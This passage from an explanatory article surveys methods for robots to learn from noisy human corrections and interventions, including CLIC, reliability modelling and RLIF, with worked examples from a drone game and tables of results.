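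These tests favored the method because the researchers set q to the actual error rate and appear to have flipped a fixed share of the answers in each batch, which kept the number of mistakes within the allowance. Real mistakes vary from batch to batch. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of ten-answer batches contain more than two mistakes, and the chance that ten batches in a row stay within the limit is 2%. Allowing four mistakes per batch raises that chance to 72%, but each batch then rules out less. A separate test on the walking task suggests that allowing too many mistakes is better than allowing too few. With 20% of answers wrong, setting q to 30% made little difference, whereas setting it to zero lowered performance considerably.

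Much of this would carry over to directional corrections. Each candidate is either consistent with a correction or not, so a learner could count how many of ten corrections each candidate satisfies. The learner would not need to choose its questions, because every correction cuts through the middle of the hypothesis space and splits the candidates.

The candidates that pass at least eight of ten tests form 45 overlapping pieces, one for each choice of eight tests, and their union may not be convex. The method for finding the largest ellipsoid would then no longer work, so the learner would have to sample candidates, as the preference method does. Lessons would also have to be longer, because the drone game's limit of 25 corrections allows only two full batches.

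Batches would, however, let the learner detect problems with the corrections. Suppose the corridor robot keeps its guess of 2.5 m/s during ten taps, seven "slower" and three "faster". Under the direction inequality, limits below 2.5 get seven votes and limits above it get three, so none of them reaches the required eight. Only the guess itself survives, because it scores zero on every tap and that counts as agreement. When the other candidates are all eliminated like this, the designer can infer that the person made more mistakes than expected or had mixed motives. A learner that cuts after each tap always has other candidates left, so it never gives this warning.

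### A set of acceptable actions instead of a target

Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to learners that adjust the policy directly. Their method, CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), treats a correction as a set of acceptable actions instead of one target.

Suppose the best speed for a robot is 2 m/s. It drives at 1 m/s, and a person says "faster". A learner like COACH adds a fixed step, say 0.2 m/s, and stores 1.2 m/s as the right answer. That target is an improvement at first, but it stays in the training data and pulls the robot back once later corrections have brought it to 1.8 m/s. The correction was valid, but the target the learner derived from it is out of date. Deleting old corrections would fix this but waste them. CLIC instead stores something like "above 1.1 m/s", which still holds at 1.8 m/s and at 2 m/s.

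When an action has several values, the set is a cone that opens in the direction of the correction. The designer chooses its opening angle, α, up to 180 degrees, where the cone becomes a half-space. If corrections can be up to 45 degrees off, the cone must open at least 90 degrees to guarantee that it contains the best action. In a simulated task with corrections exactly 45 degrees off, success fell once α dropped below 90 degrees. With accurate corrections, success fell once α went above 120 degrees, because wide cones include too many bad actions.

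The cone has a soft edge, so the learner multiplies the probability its policy gives each action by a number that falls smoothly from nearly one inside the cone to nearly zero outside. A wrong correction therefore makes good actions less likely without ruling them out. But the correction stays in the training data, so the learner needs enough other corrections to outweigh it.

In four simulated manipulation tasks, a scripted teacher compared its own action with the robot's at every other step and gave feedback when they differed by more than a set amount. The table shows average success rates for two versions of CLIC and for Diffusion Policy, a leading imitation method that treats each correction as an exact target. One version of CLIC uses the cone, and the other uses a ball around the teacher's action, which makes sense only if the size of the correction is meaningful.

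| Feedback | CLIC, cone | CLIC, ball | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate actions | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Actions with random noise | 91% | 94% | 34% |
| Direction 45° off, size kept | 88% | 96% | 30% |
| Accurate direction, no size | 93% | 0% | 2% |

The last row is closest to a directional correction. In that row, a neural-network version of COACH succeeded 39% of the time. The ball failed completely because it is centred a small step from the robot's current action and usually excludes the best action.

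No experiment combined the two difficulties in the bottom rows. The test without sizes used perfect directions, and the test with wrong directions kept the sizes. No test included a reversed correction either. Li and colleagues define direction noise as less than 90 degrees, so every noisy correction still pointed partly toward the best action. Their convergence proof also assumes that each set contains at least one best action, but no cone contains one after a reversed correction. CLIC therefore tolerates imprecise directions, but nobody has shown how it performs when someone presses "up" instead of "down".

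The tests on a real robot arm support the same conclusion but don't establish it. The arm used relative corrections to its motion or grip to learn to catch a swinging or flying ball, a task too fast for a person to demonstrate well.

By the end of training, the learner always caught the ball within two attempts, and 40% of the time it caught it on the first. In a marble-pouring task, the teacher first supplied whole actions, then switched to relative corrections for fine adjustments, and the success rate reached 90%. Neither test included a comparison with another method or a count of wrong corrections.

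### Estimating how reliable a person is

A learner can also estimate how often a particular person is right and weigh their feedback accordingly. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. In their model, the chance that a person prefers motion A to motion B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

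where r is the value of each motion to that person and β is their reliability. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the better motion.

Suppose a learner considers two reward functions equally likely. One rates A higher by 1 and the other rates B higher by 1. The first is true, but the person picks B by mistake. If the learner assumes β = 1, the probability it assigns to the true function falls from 50% to 27%. With β = 5, it falls to 0.7%. A hard cut, the limit as β grows, reduces it to zero.

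Overestimating a person's reliability is more harmful than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when the person makes a mistake, the true reward function looks exponentially less likely as the assumed reliability, β, rises. If the person makes no mistakes, the true function fits the answers best whatever β the learner assumes, so a low β only makes the learner less confident.

To estimate β, they first ask the person to give feedback on tasks where the learner already knows the right answer. In their simulations, 20 such answers were enough for the learner to do about as well as one that knew the true β. Results were worse when the simulated person had a consistent bias. Fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or who noticed only the most intense moments of a motion, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen next. The best β for an optimist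 varied widely between tasks, so a value fitted on practice tasks was a poor guide for the real task.

In a user study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people found easy.

The study didn't include directional corrections, but calibration would suit the drone game. The player could practise with a gate whose position has been given to the learner, and the learner could count the valid taps. Twenty taps would give only a rough estimate. If 16 were valid, the player's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and the learner should use a rate near the lower end. Calibration would also reveal a player who has the keys the wrong way round. The model can't represent such a player because β doesn't go below zero, so a learner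 that fitted the model would disregard that player's taps.

### Learning from the fact that someone stepped in

People may notice that something is going wrong without knowing how to fix it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the learner a reward of −1 for the step just before each intervention and 0 for every other step. The learner uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that makes people intervene less. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the learner is trained to avoid getting into that position, without having to conclude that braking hard was the best response.

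The method assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the robot's action is bad. In the simulations, the expert stepped in about 95% of the time when a separate reference rated the expert's action better than the robot's by a set amount, and about 5% of the time otherwise. The expert could therefore be good at spotting mistakes even if it was bad at fixing them. The next table compares this approach with interventions at random moments and with HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's actions. A score of 100 matches a reference expert.

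| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, well-timed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With weak experts, good timing accounts for much of the result. When Luo and colleagues made the reference less accurate, so that the expert misjudged when to step in, the learner did worse. But the hopping robot scored 75 even when a weak expert intervened at random, and random timing contains no information about what the robot did wrong. Some of the benefit must come from elsewhere, perhaps the starting data or the reinforcement learning itself.

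In tests of the method with a human operator, a real robot arm also learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

Reversed keys don't affect a learner of this kind, because it doesn't need to know which key the person pressed, but it does depend on when they pressed it. The people whom Teegavarapu and colleagues observed tended to step in after progress had stalled, and a stall can build up over many steps. The penalty may then land on a step that didn't cause the stall, although reinforcement learning can attribute some of the penalty to earlier steps. In the drone game, early taps from impatient players would penalise the drone for keeping a safe distance from the gate.

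*MILE* (2025) models the probability that a person intervenes as depending on what they believe the robot is about to do, how bad the outcome could be and how much effort stepping in takes. If the model of the person's beliefs is right, a learner can allow for needless interventions by someone who misjudges the robot.

Timing may not help much in learning a safety rule. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that the timing of physical corrections helped a robot recognise a person's goal earlier, but added little when the robot had to learn precise constraints on the task. The position of a gate's top bar is such a constraint. Teegavarapu and colleagues also use the content of corrections, but only as soft guidance, because so many of the corrections they recorded were no improvement.

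### When more corrections make things worse

Averaging, voting and soft weighting all rely on right corrections outnumbering wrong ones. If each of five independent corrections is right with probability p, the chance that most of them are right is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For someone who is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. For someone who is right 40% of the time, it is right only 32% of the time, and extra corrections widen the gap:

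| Corrections in the vote | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 79% | 21% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 85% | 15% |

The figures also hold only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose four players in five are always right and the fifth always confuses two keys. A single tap from a random player is right 80% of the time, as in the second column. But if one random player gives all 25 taps, the majority is also right only 80% of the time, because the fifth player makes the same mistake in every tap. Voting across players would help here, but not if they all watch through the same misleading camera.

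Voting can also do harm in some places even when a player's average reliability is high. In the earlier example, the player's taps are valid 95% of the time in open air and 30% of the time near the gate, or 82% overall. A vote of five is right 99.9% of the time in open air, where the drone is in little danger. Near the gate it is right 16% of the time, about half as often as a single tap. A learner that estimated reliability from all the taps together would treat these votes as reliable and become more confident in the wrong rule with each one. To avoid this, the calibration flights have to pass close to the known gate, and the learner has to estimate reliability separately for small safety margins.
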